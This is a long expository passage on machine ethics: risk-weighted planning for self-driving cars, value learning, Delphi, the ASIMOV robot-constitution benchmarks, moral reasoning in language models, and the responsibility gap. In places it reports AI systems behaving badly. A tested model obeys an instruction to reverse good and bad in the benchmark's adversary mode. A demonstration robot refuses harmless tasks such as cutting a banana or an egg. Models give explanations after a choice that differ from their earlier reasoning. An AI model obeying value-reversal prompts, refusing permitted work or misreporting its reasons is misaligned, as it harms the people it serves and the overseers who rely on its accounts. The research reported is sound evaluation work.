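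The planner first looks for paths on which nobody's risk exceeds a limit. If staying behind a cyclist meets this limit and overtaking doesn't, the car stays behind. The limit can't be zero, or the car would never move. Because it applies to each manoeuvre separately, many small risks can also add up to a large one, a weakness that Jackson and Smith found in thresholds. If no path meets the limit, the planner considers only risk, not speed or comfort.

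To compare the remaining paths, it adds the cost of lost time and discomfort to a risk cost with three main parts:

- **Bayes:** the average risk of all road users. Minimising it is the utilitarian part.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between two road users.
- **Maximin:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this part to Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

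The parts can conflict. Suppose a car overtaking a cyclist can stay close to her or move towards the middle of the road, where another car is approaching. The probabilities in this example are far higher than in real traffic, to keep the figures readable.

| | Close to the cyclist | Towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.010 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 |
| Passenger | 0.010 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.004 |
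| Oncoming driver | 0 | 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.004 |
| Total risk | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Keeping close to the cyclist gives the lower total risk, but she bears almost all of it. Moving to the middle halves her risk and raises the total, which is the Bayes cost, from 0.003 to 0.004. The equality cost is about 0.0053 for keeping close and 0 for moving to the middle. With equal weights, the two costs add up to 0.0083 for keeping close and 0.004 for moving to the middle, so the car moves to the middle. It would keep close only if the equality cost had less than about 0.19 times the weight of the Bayes cost.

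The maximin part doesn't help the cyclist, because the greatest possible harm is 0.8 on both paths and halving the probability of hitting her doesn't change that. A designer who wants to protect the person at greatest *risk* would have to replace H with R in this part of the formula.

The equality part has a more serious problem. Suppose a third path gives the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver a risk of 0.008 each. Compared with keeping close to the cyclist, it helps nobody and endangers two more people. But its Bayes cost is 0.008 and its equality cost is 0, so its total is 0.008, compared with 0.0083 for keeping close. If these were the only two paths, the planner would choose the equal-risk path. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it breaks Harsanyi's condition that what is better for somebody and worse for nobody is better overall. Giving extra weight to high risks,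 as a prioritarian would, also protects the cyclist and avoids this result.

Another part of the formula gives less weight to a person's risk if they are responsible for the danger, for example by running a red light. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop, though they acknowledge that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. They also insist that the planner must never try to harm a responsible person for no benefit. As written, however, the formula subtracts a share of that person's full risk from an average over everyone. With three road users and a share above one third, the combined cost of the average and the reduction falls as that person's risk rises. This is probably a slip, and dividing the reduction by the number of road users would correct it.

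Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They gave its principles equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that counted only the car's own risk and another that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks, the car was about as safe with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower. The simulated accidents gave less clear support, as total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. There were few accidents, so the risk figures are better evidence, but they come from the same model the planner used to minimise risk.

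The trolley problem's question of who should be harmed remains when cars plan by risk. The car that moves to the middle will probably hit nobody on any single trip, but over millions of trips, the manufacturer's choice of path determines roughly how many cyclists and how many passengers will get hurt. Unlike in the trolley problem, the choice doesn't single out any particular person in advance, which makes it easier to justify to each person affected.

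Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to be set by social consensus and suggest that users might have some choice. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, considers whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". The 2015 surveys are a reason to think they should, at least for risks to other people, because many buyers would probably choose settings that protected themselves and shifted the risk to the cyclist.

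### What companies do

Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, but outsiders know little about how their software weighs one person's risk against another's. In *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho (2022) compared the scientific literature with reports from companies that develop self-driving cars. Trolley cases dominated the literature. The companies did not discuss them directly, but they mentioned extreme situations in which a crash is unavoidable and accepted that accidents would continue. They seemed to prefer designs that reduced their liability by following traffic rules and avoiding collisions.

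Carmakers also have a commercial reason to avoid discussing trolley cases. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested that the company's self-driving cars would save their occupants first. After an outcry, the company said that neither programmers nor machines had the right to weigh human lives. In 2021 Germany wrote part of its ethics commission's advice into law. The law requires driverless cars to put human life above property and animals. If a car can't avoid endangering someone, its software must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

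A company can follow that law without deciding how much room its cars should give a cyclist on a narrow road, but the cars will leave some distance anyway. An inspector who can't see the software could still measure that distance and compare it with the distance the same cars keep from a lorry.

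## Norms learned from people and from language models

In the *bottom-up* approach to machine ethics, a machine learns norms from people instead of following a theory or list of duties written by its designers. It can infer people's priorities from their behaviour, learn from their verdicts on cases or, more recently, learn from the huge quantity of human writing on which companies train language models.

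### Inferring values from behaviour

A robot that plans with a Markov decision process starts with a reward and works out how to act. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from someone's actions a reward that would explain them. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000.

Suppose an experienced nurse operates the care robot remotely for a month, and its designer wants to learn from her choices how bad she thinks serious harm is. Since people don't always choose the best act, many methods assume only that they choose better acts more often:

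P(a) = exp(EU(a)) / Σ exp(EU(b))

where the sum runs over all the available acts *b*. With the other figures in the medication table, the probability that the nurse reminds the resident is about 0.74 if serious harm counts as −100. If it counts as −300, the probability is about 0.18, because notifying is then the better act. A designer who at first considered the two values equally likely should, after seeing one reminder, give −100 a probability of 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.18), or about 0.8.

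Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a person does, because no action is then worse than any other. Designers therefore have to add assumptions about which reward functions are plausible.

The bigger difficulty for ethics is that the method treats what the nurse does as what she values. If she accepts refusals late in her shift because eleven other residents are waiting, the robot will learn that the harm hardly matters. The designer could add time pressure to the model, but would first have to decide which of the nurse's choices were regrettable, and the record of the nurse's behaviour doesn't show that.

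### Votes and verdicts

Asking for verdicts avoids part of this problem, since a nurse can say that someone should have reported a refusal even if she was too busy to do it herself. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, who included members of the Moral Machine team, built an automatic voting system from about 18 million of that website's comparisons. It works in three steps:

1. For each of 1.3 million visitors, estimate how much weight they gave to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of people or their ages.
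2. Average the weights over all the visitors.
3. When a new dilemma arises, score each option with the average weights and choose the highest.

The team proved that, under their assumptions, several common voting rules would pick the same option, including the Borda count.

Averaging can still overrule a majority. The model assumes that everyone's answers contain the same amount of randomness, so a consistent voter gets larger weights than a hesitant one. Suppose two residents would each want the robot to accept a particular refusal 60 per cent of the time, and a third would want it to call a nurse 99 per cent of the time. Their weights for calling are about −0.25, −0.25 and 2.33. The average is 0.61, so the robot calls the nurse, although two of the three residents favour accepting the refusal.

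In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a language model that produced moral judgments of situations described in ordinary words. They trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgments, mostly from American crowd workers. Its answers varied somewhat with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong. In the team's tests, people agreed with about 92 per cent of its answers. But when the team put it online, users soon found that it labelled genocide acceptable if the genocide made everybody happy.

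Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project. Delphi's training data record what certain people said about certain sentences, but its answers took the form "it's wrong" or "you should". As the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed, statements about what is don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. Talat and colleagues also argued that averaging many people's verdicts hides their disagreements, and that nobody can hold a model accountable for its judgments as they could a person.

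Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was descriptive, meaning that it predicted what people like those in its data would say, and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They compared their method with an early proposal by Rawls to look for moral principles in the judgments of competent people. They also argued that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so declining to teach them any norms is not a neutral choice. They suggested combining learned judgments with top-down constraints.

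This is a good defence of Delphi as a survey tool, but it doesn't help a robot's designer. Making a robot act on the prediction "most people would call this wrong" requires the same extra premise as programming a car from surveys, that machines should do what most people want. That premise is reasonable for table manners, but much weaker for a private matter such as whether Ben takes a tablet that makes him dizzy. A crowd worker's quick verdict on one sentence is also not what Rawls meant by a considered judgment.

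### A constitution made from pictures and injury reports

General-purpose language models pick up moral judgments like Delphi's from their training text, and many robots now rely on related models. A *vision-language model* takes in images and text and answers in text. A *vision-language-action model* turns the same kinds of input into movements. Designers can give a robot that uses either kind of model its norms in plain English. In 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

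Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a *robot constitution*. To use one, a designer puts its text at the start of every request to the model. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know which constitution leads a model to the best judgments, so they built a test called the ASIMOV benchmark. They drew its questions from three kinds of material:

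- **Altered photographs.** The team took frames from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made it. The first model then invented a context for the scene, with good, bad and neutral instructions.
- **Injury reports.** The team used 338,265 cases that American hospitals recorded in 2023. A model rewrote them as situations, such as a woman of 68 who fetches a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet.
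- **Dilemmas.** Some came from science fiction, and others from a model's attempts to find exceptions to rules. In one, a robot that may not refuse requests has to make as many paper clips as possible.

Whether an instruction is sensible or dangerous can depend on its context. A demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw to cut a table's leg, but a robot butler clearing the table may not. The full collection contains almost three million instructions, but nearly all are training material that no human has labelled. People judged 1,140 instructions from the validation set as desirable or undesirable, and a model's *alignment* score is the percentage of its answers that match theirs.

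The rules also came from the photographs. For each altered scene, the model wrote rules that would prevent the bad outcome, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program then went through thousands of rules and added each one to the constitution only if the constitution didn't already cover it and the rule created no ethical conflict.

Finally, the team had a model amend the rules by repeatedly generating a case in which following a rule goes wrong and adding a clause to deal with it. For Asimov's First Law, the model generated the case of a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because cutting the patient is an injury, and it added an instruction to minimise harm.

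### How the constitutions scored

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In normal mode, they asked the model whether an instruction violated the constitution. In adversary mode, which imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted, they also told it to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal (%) | Adversary (%) | Average (%) |
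|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| The same, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
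| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The longest constitution in the table had the highest average of all 339. In normal mode, it scored only 2.6 points higher than Asimov's laws and 4.1 points higher than using no constitution. With 1,140 labelled instructions, chance alone typically shifts a score by about one point, and some of the lead is probably luck because this was the best of 339 candidates. The choice of constitution therefore made a modest difference to a model whose judgments were already decent.

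Asimov's laws did surprisingly well for rules written for fiction, but their effect on the injury questions depended on the model. They lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6 to 92.0. The best score on these questions, 94.7 per cent, came from Gemini with six generated rules. People had labelled only 163 of the injury instructions, so these differences amount to about two to eight answers.

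Most of the difference in the averages comes from adversary mode. Without a constitution, the model obeyed the instruction to reverse good and bad, and it did worse than guessing. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, because the model without a constitution was asked a more ambiguous question, whether an instruction was undesirable. They suggest that the reversal has less effect with long constitutions because their rules are specific. A model can apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without any concept of what is good.

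But at 298,000 characters, this constitution is about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it, and few care homes could review this one properly. The 32 rules from science fiction are one twenty-fourth as long and scored only two points lower on average.

Amending the rules helped the generated ones but hurt Asimov's laws, perhaps because a phrase like "minimise harm" replaces a flat prohibition with a judgment, which a model with reversed values will make badly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the amended laws also did worse in normal mode.

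In a smaller test, amending Asimov's laws appeared to help. The team showed the model seven commands from attacks on a simulated self-driving car, such as driving into a pedestrian. With a four-law version of Asimov's code, the model caught five of them, and after five rounds of amendments it caught all seven. But every command was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored seven out of seven. Gemini also caught all seven without a constitution when the team prompted it to reason first and reminded it that the situation was real.

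### What kind of ethics a constitution contains

One of the shorter generated constitutions has 18 rules that belong to different moral traditions. The robot should obtain consent before it acts, which is a duty to the person affected. It should keep its workspace tidy to prevent accidents, a rule of thumb justified by its results. It should communicate respectfully and politely, which describes character as much as conduct.

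Some very short constitutions come closer to a single theory. Anthropic's instruction to do what is best for humanity is consequentialist, and the "good person" instruction resembles Hursthouse's criterion of right action. After amendment, these scored 86.2 and 88.8 per cent respectively in normal mode, while Asimov's original duties scored 85.1. These scores are too close for a designer to tell from the benchmark which theory is right. The benchmark's easier questions, such as whether to leave a lit stove unattended, have the same answer under all three theories.

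The theories would diverge when rules conflict, and the generated constitutions provide little guidance for resolving such conflicts. Unlike Asimov's laws, which are ranked, the 18 rules put safety and well-being first but are otherwise unranked. If a resident refuses her dose, for example, the robot should tell the appropriate staff about potential problems, but also respect her privacy and get consent before it acts. If safety has strict (lexicographic) priority, the robot would call a nurse about every refusal, while a looser priority would leave the decision to the model.

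Such a constitution works like Ross's list of prima facie duties, with a language model supplying the judgment that Ross expected from a person. Sermanet and colleagues accept that a constitution needs a model with common sense to interpret it, and they leave detecting conflicts between rules to future work. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items. It also refused to let someone cut an egg, which it classified as a living thing.

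The adversary test shows roughly how much of the moral content comes from the text and how much from the model. Reversing the model's values lowered the "good person" constitution's score by 27.5 points and the longest constitution's by 6.8. A designer who installs a short, appealing constitution is therefore relying mostly on judgments the model learned in training.

Talat and colleagues' objection applies here too. Sermanet and colleagues ranked the constitutions by agreement with human votes, not by how many injuries they prevented or by any argument that they were right. But a generated rule has one advantage over Delphi's verdicts, because people can read and reject it. One rule forbade the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision. This rule would be useless in most homes, but the researchers note that a hospital might want to keep it.

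### Whether language models follow one theory

If the model's own judgment settles conflicts, a designer will want to know whether its reasoning is deontological or consequentialist. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 640 trolley problems in the style of the Moral Machine. Each problem put two groups of one to five people in danger, and the groups differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. The model had to choose which group to save and explain why.

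The researchers read about 100 answers and listed 16 reasons. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people with the most years left, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law. Another language model then sorted the answers. It found about 86 per cent of the reasons that the researchers had marked by hand in a sample.

The models drew on more than one moral theory. They gave more deontological than consequentialist reasons when they had to reason before choosing, but mostly consequentialist reasons when they chose first and explained afterwards. Every model also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and this difference was greater in more capable models.

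The effect of group size needn't be inconsistent. Someone who thinks each person has an equal claim to rescue could save the larger group when the numbers differ and toss a coin when they are equal. The classification is also debatable. It omits virtue ethics and treats saving the vulnerable as deontological, although a prioritarian would do so to produce better outcomes.

The reasons a language model gives before a choice can differ from those it gives afterwards, and this matters more when the model controls a robot. Suppose a care home asks its robot in the morning why it called the nurse at midnight. The robot might cite the risk to the resident's health, although what it wrote before the call was about a duty to report. Staff who wanted to correct its behaviour would then address the wrong reason. A designer should therefore have the robot record its reasoning before it acts. Even that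 record may be incomplete, because the text a model writes doesn't necessarily show what caused its choice.

### When the dilemma is a picture

Those trolley problems were all in words, whereas a robot mostly works from a camera. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this makes a difference. They wrote a program that generates moral dilemmas both as short texts and as pictures in the style of a video game, with the text of the dilemma printed in the image. They gave each dilemma to six models in three ways:

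- as text alone;
- as a picture that the model first had to describe in words, before deciding from its own description;
- as a picture alone.

Comparing the last two separates the effect of the image itself from the effect of the extra detail. The researchers also checked that the models could read the printed text almost perfectly.

The first experiment varied only the numbers, from saving one life by sacrificing ten to saving ten by sacrificing one. Given text, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B chose to act with probability about 0.1 in the worst case and 0.6 in the best. Given pictures, its probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. LLaVA, an open research model with little safety training, went from almost never acting to almost always acting. When the models decided from their own descriptions of the pictures, most of them behaved much as they did with text.

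Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in humans, but the experiment doesn't show that the models have anything like intuition. In other tests, pictures made models more willing to put their own interest above loyalty to friends and more likely to treat people of different backgrounds as equivalent. The researchers count the second change as a loss of social values, but it could be an improvement under the German rules for automated driving, which forbid distinctions based on personal features.

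The six models are no longer the newest, and game-like pictures differ from a camera's view of a bedroom. The larger of two related models was more consistent, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Still, a developer can't assume that a robot that passed a written ethics test will make the same choices from camera images. A robot could first describe the scene in words and then decide from that description, which staff could read later. This takes time, and it has the same weakness as the robot-arm governor that relied on descriptions.

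### From the test to the room

The second version of Google DeepMind's benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, does test how models interpret moving scenes. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos of accidents, and 164 images paired with a limit on what the robot's body could do. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

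The largest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in about 92 per cent of the written scenarios. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would reduce the danger, and the best scored 74 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising the injury was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude's was 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment for stepping in to within half a second on 56 per cent of the videos.

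The models had the most trouble with the robot's physical limits. A model might be given a limit of 10 kilograms per arm and then have to point to the objects the robot could lift. The models chose at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. More time to reason and extra training on such limits both helped. Small, fast models of the kind that can run on the robot itself generally did worse than large ones.

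By July 2026 the scores on related tests were much higher. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's new model for planning a robot's tasks is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Utomo (2026) gives the figures from Google's chart in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post.

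| Model | Follows safety instructions (%) | Detects people within a metre (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 | 77.1 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9 | 93.0 |

Google had released the model in the first row only in April, and it did worse on both tests than general-purpose models not built for robots. These are Google's tests of its own product, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

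Google's third version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These abilities are closer to what a care robot needs than judging whether a sentence is acceptable. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, objects that the benchmark still checks a model under test conditions, and doesn't certify the whole machine or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

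A system with high test accuracy can still make many errors in use. Suppose a checker with the longest constitution's normal score of 87.7 per cent judges 1,000 instructions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and is equally accurate on both kinds. It will stop about 9 of the dangerous instructions but also refuse about 122 of the 990 harmless ones, and the staff may well start to ignore it. A robot that detects 93 per cent of the people who come close will miss more than one a day if this happens 20 times a day.

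Developers therefore add other safeguards beneath the language model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which reasoning about safety comes first and lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, act when necessary. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the models' ability to stop when people enter the area is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The model card for the new planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A company that used it to hand out medicine in a care home would break those terms.

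A robot that could spot every unsafe instruction would still have to decide what to do when a resident refuses a dose. A sensible person might tell it to accept the refusal, remind her or notify a nurse, so a safety check could pass all three instructions. The robot would still have to notice that she is upset, choose among the three and find the right words before she falls asleep.

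## Whether robots can be moral agents and should be built as such

A *moral agent* is something whose actions can be morally right or wrong, and most philosophers add that it can deserve praise or blame. Suppose a resident refuses her insulin and asks the care robot to tell nobody, but the robot notifies a nurse anyway. If that was wrong, whether the robot did wrong, or only the people who built and installed it, depends on whether the robot is a moral agent. People could decide to build robots that make moral decisions without settling whether such robots are moral agents, but many arguments about whether to build them depend on that question.

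### What a moral agent needs

Arguments that robots are not moral agents usually have two premises: moral agents need a certain property, and robots lack it. Philosophers disagree mostly about the first premise.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed an undemanding account of moral agency. Their agent must interact with its surroundings (interactivity), change its own state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and change the rules by which it does so (adaptability). An agent that meets these conditions is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. The care robot hears the refusal and replies without anyone steering it. If it also learns from nurses' feedback when to call, it is a moral agent on this account, while a pill dispenser with a timed lock is not.

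Floridi and Sanders separated *accountability*, which means being the source of some good or harm, from *responsibility*, which means deserving praise or blame, and they did not conclude that anyone should blame such a robot. People may correct, disconnect or delete an accountable machine. Accountability helps an engineer find the faulty part of a large system, but it doesn't establish whether the robot wronged the resident. The third condition, adaptability, also has an odd result. If a company switches off the robot's learning before selling it, the robot stops being a moral agent, even though it makes the same decision about the same resident. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, avoid this by reading adaptability as the ability to act on ethical judgments in complex and novel situations, which a robot could do without further learning.

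In 2009 Kenneth Einar Himma set a much higher standard. He held that a moral agent makes free choices, deliberates about what it ought to do, and understands moral rules well enough to apply them correctly in clear cases. He argued that this requires consciousness, and *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) summarises three of his reasons: actions result from intentional states, such as beliefs and wishes, which are mental states; an agent needs a first-person point of view from which to act; and it would be odd to praise or resent something without conscious states. The robot stores a number for the resident's risk but doesn't understand that she might die, so by this standard it isn't a moral agent when it notifies the nurse.

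The first of these reasons is open to doubt, because people have many beliefs they aren't conscious of at the moment. Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, could say that the robot's stored number works somewhat like a belief. The third reason fits ordinary practice only roughly, since people blame companies, which feel nothing (although their employees do). No one has a reliable test for consciousness either. In a story Stenseke tells, a teenager suggests that a robot may only be pretending to feel, and a psychologist asks what proof anyone has that he isn't pretending too.

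Another requirement is that the agent's decisions be its own. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane when a crash is unavoidable and swerves towards the smaller number, because that will maximise happiness. They call it a very simple artificial moral agent. Stenseke describes almost the same car and doubts that it is one, because it follows code that records somebody else's decision. The care robot is harder to classify if it has learned from feedback when to call, since nobody wrote its rule. But people also get most of their values from parents and teachers, so the origin of a value can't be what matters. It seems more important that a person can ask whether her teachers were right, which a robot that can only match the nurses' verdicts can't do.

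Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that moral decisions are personal in a way that no machine's decisions could be. In his example, Adam must decide whether doctors should keep his father alive or let him die so that his organs can save three other people. Adam asks an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest, which is sensible because anyone could do the sum for him. Sparrow considers Adam shallow because the decision remains Adam's whatever the app suggests, and any remorse will be about *his* decision.

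Sparrow argues that a machine's decisions aren't decisions *for* the machine in this sense, because it has no life that guilt could damage or forgiveness could change. A nurse who had broken the resident's confidence might lie awake over it, but the robot would carry on as usual. If the robot apologised, nobody could tell whether it was sincere, and Sparrow thinks an apology is neither sincere nor insincere if people can't tell the difference. He also denies that machines have moral authority. They can advise us only as a book can, since advice gets part of its weight from the life of the person giving it.

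Adam's fault may lie partly in how little he thinks, since he would be just as shallow if he obeyed a priest without reflection. Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly above that of a *New York Times* ethics columnist. Sparrow can reply that a book also provides good sentences, so this finding doesn't refute him. His argument is persuasive against the claim that a robot is wise or remorseful, but it doesn't show that a robot can't choose well among the three acts in the medication case. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and convey more or less respect.

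Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2015. They held that a good moral agent acts for the right reasons and that machines can't act for reasons at all, so even a weapon that always chose the right target would not be a good moral agent. They compared it with a soldier who obeys the laws of war but fights out of racial hatred. Most people would be uneasy about deploying him.

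A nurse in the care home might report every refusal because she enjoys getting residents into trouble. Her motive is bad, but if the resident needs help, reporting may still be right, just as a doctor may give the correct dose of morphine with a bad motive. Her motive also gives us a practical reason to worry, because someone who enjoys residents' distress will probably harm them when she can. The robot has no malice that could lead it to harm them. If it notifies a nurse when it should, the resident gets the help she needs, though not the concern that a kind nurse would have shown her.

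### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a robot isn't responsible for what it does, there may be no human who is. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it, and that the makers of a learning machine lose some of that ability. He called the result the *responsibility gap*.

Suppose nurses usually dismiss the robot's alerts about refusals by talkative residents, who tend to be fine, and the robot learns to ignore those refusals. One evening a resident refuses her insulin. She is talkative because she is confused, but the robot calls nobody, and by morning she is dangerously ill. No programmer wrote the rule the robot followed, and the nurses did nothing unreasonable by dismissing pointless alerts.

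Sparrow applied this kind of argument to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered, it may be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that it was unpredictable, or the officer who sent it, who did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Since Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

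The argument is weaker if we distinguish a particular accident from a type of accident. Suppose tests show that the robot misses one emergency in 10,000 refusals, and the company's robots deal with 200,000 refusals a year. The company can't predict which residents the robots will fail, but it should expect about 20 missed emergencies a year. It can decide whether to sell the robot, whether to let it learn from dismissed alerts, and whether to exempt insulin from anything it learns.

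One way philosophers have proposed to close the gap is to share the responsibility. Formosa and Ryan cite Nyholm's comparison with a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. The company, the care home and the manager who ignored earlier complaints might each be partly responsible for the missed call. But each share could become so small that nobody changes anything.

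Another response is to assign responsibility in advance. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed in 2015 that all users of self-driving cars pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the risks they impose on others. If the care robots caused 20 serious injuries a year, each requiring £500,000 in compensation, and there were 4,000 robots, the annual premium would be £2,500 per robot. This would compensate the families, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted a particular person punished. John Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*. It's doubtful that the wish to punish deserves to be satisfied when nobody was at fault.

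The third proposal is that someone accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The director of a care home could make a similar promise, and would then have a strong reason to refuse a badly tested robot. The promise is much less useful if the person making it has no power to refuse the robot. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A night nurse who nominally supervises 30 robots would be in that position.

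By 2021 Sparrow held that designers or users become responsible for whatever a machine does in situations they could not anticipate. This seems to conflict with his earlier argument, unless they are at fault for using an unpredictable machine where the stakes were high. That explains well why reckless companies deserve blame. But if tired nurses would have missed 60 emergencies and the robots missed 20, using the robots may have been reasonable, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for those 20. The company still owes the families an explanation and compensation, and it should stop the robots from ignoring people who chat.

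### Seven reasons to build moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, put the burden of proof on those who want to build artificial moral agents. They define such an agent as a robot that reasons morally without direct human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They examine the reasons machine ethicists have given for building one and reject them all. Formosa and Ryan respond to them on each reason in turn.

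Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that robots entering hospitals and care homes don't necessarily have to reason morally, because a machine can be in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. They cite Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the operator. Formosa and Ryan agree that most machines don't need moral reasoning, but point out that a self-driving car has no time to consult anyone before a crash.

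The care robot has time to ask a nurse, which makes it look more like Corti. However, handing over the decision isn't always neutral, because asking the nurse what to do about the refusal tells her what the resident wanted kept private.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently from other machines that people make safe, such as lawnmowers with guards and lifts with door sensors. They also think the word "moral" invites users to believe that a robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough when doing nothing lets someone come to harm, when a machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. Their example of the last case is a patient who refuses medicine. A robot built only for safety might try to make sure that she always takes it, so they think a robot like the Andersons' EthEl, which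 also weighs her autonomy, is better.

They are right that safety alone would be a bad goal, but that doesn't mean the robot itself must do the weighing. The designers could consult residents and nurses, write a list of critical medicines, and have the robot accept a refusal of any other medicine. The robot would then respect residents' autonomy by using a lookup table. It would do worse than EthEl only in cases the designers didn't foresee, so the need for moral reasoning depends on how common those cases are and whether a nurse can handle them.

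One argument for building robots as moral agents is that engineers can't always predict what a complex robot will do, so it may need moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict its surroundings instead. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this was harmless because all it could do was play Go. Robbins later called this approach *envelopment*. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box where it can't hit anyone. Formosa and Ryan object that if self-driving cars had to stay in zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, people elsewhere would still be exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous. A breakdown could also force a moral choice inside the zone. Envelopment suits a bedside pill dispenser much better than a robot that has to talk to a frightened resident.

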